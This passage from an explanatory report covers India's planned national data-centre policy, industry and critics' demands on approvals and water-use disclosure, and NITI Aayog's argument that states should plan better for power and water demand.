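Junior IT minister Jitin Prasada announced the dedicated national policy on 14 October at an event held by the Central Electricity Authority, according to Mint. By 5 December there was no public draft or timetable.

Previous attempts suggest the policy could take a while. In August 2025, Computer Weekly reported that consultations on a revised policy would finish that month and that the final version should follow by the end of the year. The revision kept the 2020 draft's plans for a single window and data-centre economic zones. Prasada may have meant a later version of that draft or a new policy.

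The policy could help states use the framework even if it imposed no new duties. It would be a natural place for the common standards and templates that NITI Aayog wants from the central government. MeitY contributed to the framework and would probably write the policy, so it could reuse the framework's reporting forms and definitions with little extra work.

### What industry and its critics want

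Companies mainly ask for predictable approvals, and most of them did so before the framework existed. EY argues that differences between states' processes, timelines and compliance rules delay operators that work in several states. It wants a national baseline that leaves states some flexibility. The framework only partly provides this, because it gives states the same questions to ask, but a company expanding into five states could still face five sets of targets and five reporting forms.

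EY asks for lighter rules, but also points to the European Union, where large data centres report energy and water use to a common database, and to Singapore, which links approval of new capacity to efficiency and green energy. NITI Aayog cannot impose requirements as firm as Singapore's.

Critics want limits that a state can't waive when a big investor arrives. Rajesh Pant, the former cyber security coordinator, told Gupta that the boom "must be curbed and regulated like preserving forest cover". The comparison is a strong one, because a state needs the Union's approval to turn forest land over to other uses. Mohit Kapoor, the steel industry adviser, asked for mandatory disclosure of water use.

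The research institute TERI and the water technology company Grundfos called for the same on 3 December, along with efficiency targets and site-specific water benchmarks. Their estimates, reported in Down To Earth's *Cooling water demand in India's data centres to surge 139% by 2030* (2026), match the BBC's national totals of 150 billion litres a year now and 358 billion in 2030. If capacity grows from 1.5 GW to 8 GW over that time, as the two organisations expect, water use per megawatt would have to fall by more than half for the 2030 estimate to hold. Nobody outside the companies can check whether use is falling that much without metered figures, so the estimates support the call for disclosure, even though Grundfos would benefit from stricter water rules.

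An opinion article of 27 November, *Modi Govt's Push for Data Centres* (2026), objects to governments calling data centres "critical" to justify tax breaks and faster approvals without scrutiny. It argues that if banks and hospitals depend on data centres, governments should examine the projects more closely. NITI Aayog also wants states to treat data centres as strategic infrastructure, but it proposes more checks as a result.

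NITI Aayog responds to demands for tougher rules by saying it wants better decisions rather than more regulation. Debjani Ghosh told The Tribune's news agency that states should prepare for demand instead of facing shortages after approving projects. This argument is convincing where a bad decision hurts the people who make it. Neither a minister nor a developer wants a finished campus that can't get power, so both have reason to use better information.

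This argument is less convincing where the harm falls on others. In the example catchment, the state would collect taxes from the campus and the owner would have its building, while the people with the shallowest wells would run short of water in May. A state could do the water balance properly, foresee this, and approve the campus anyway.
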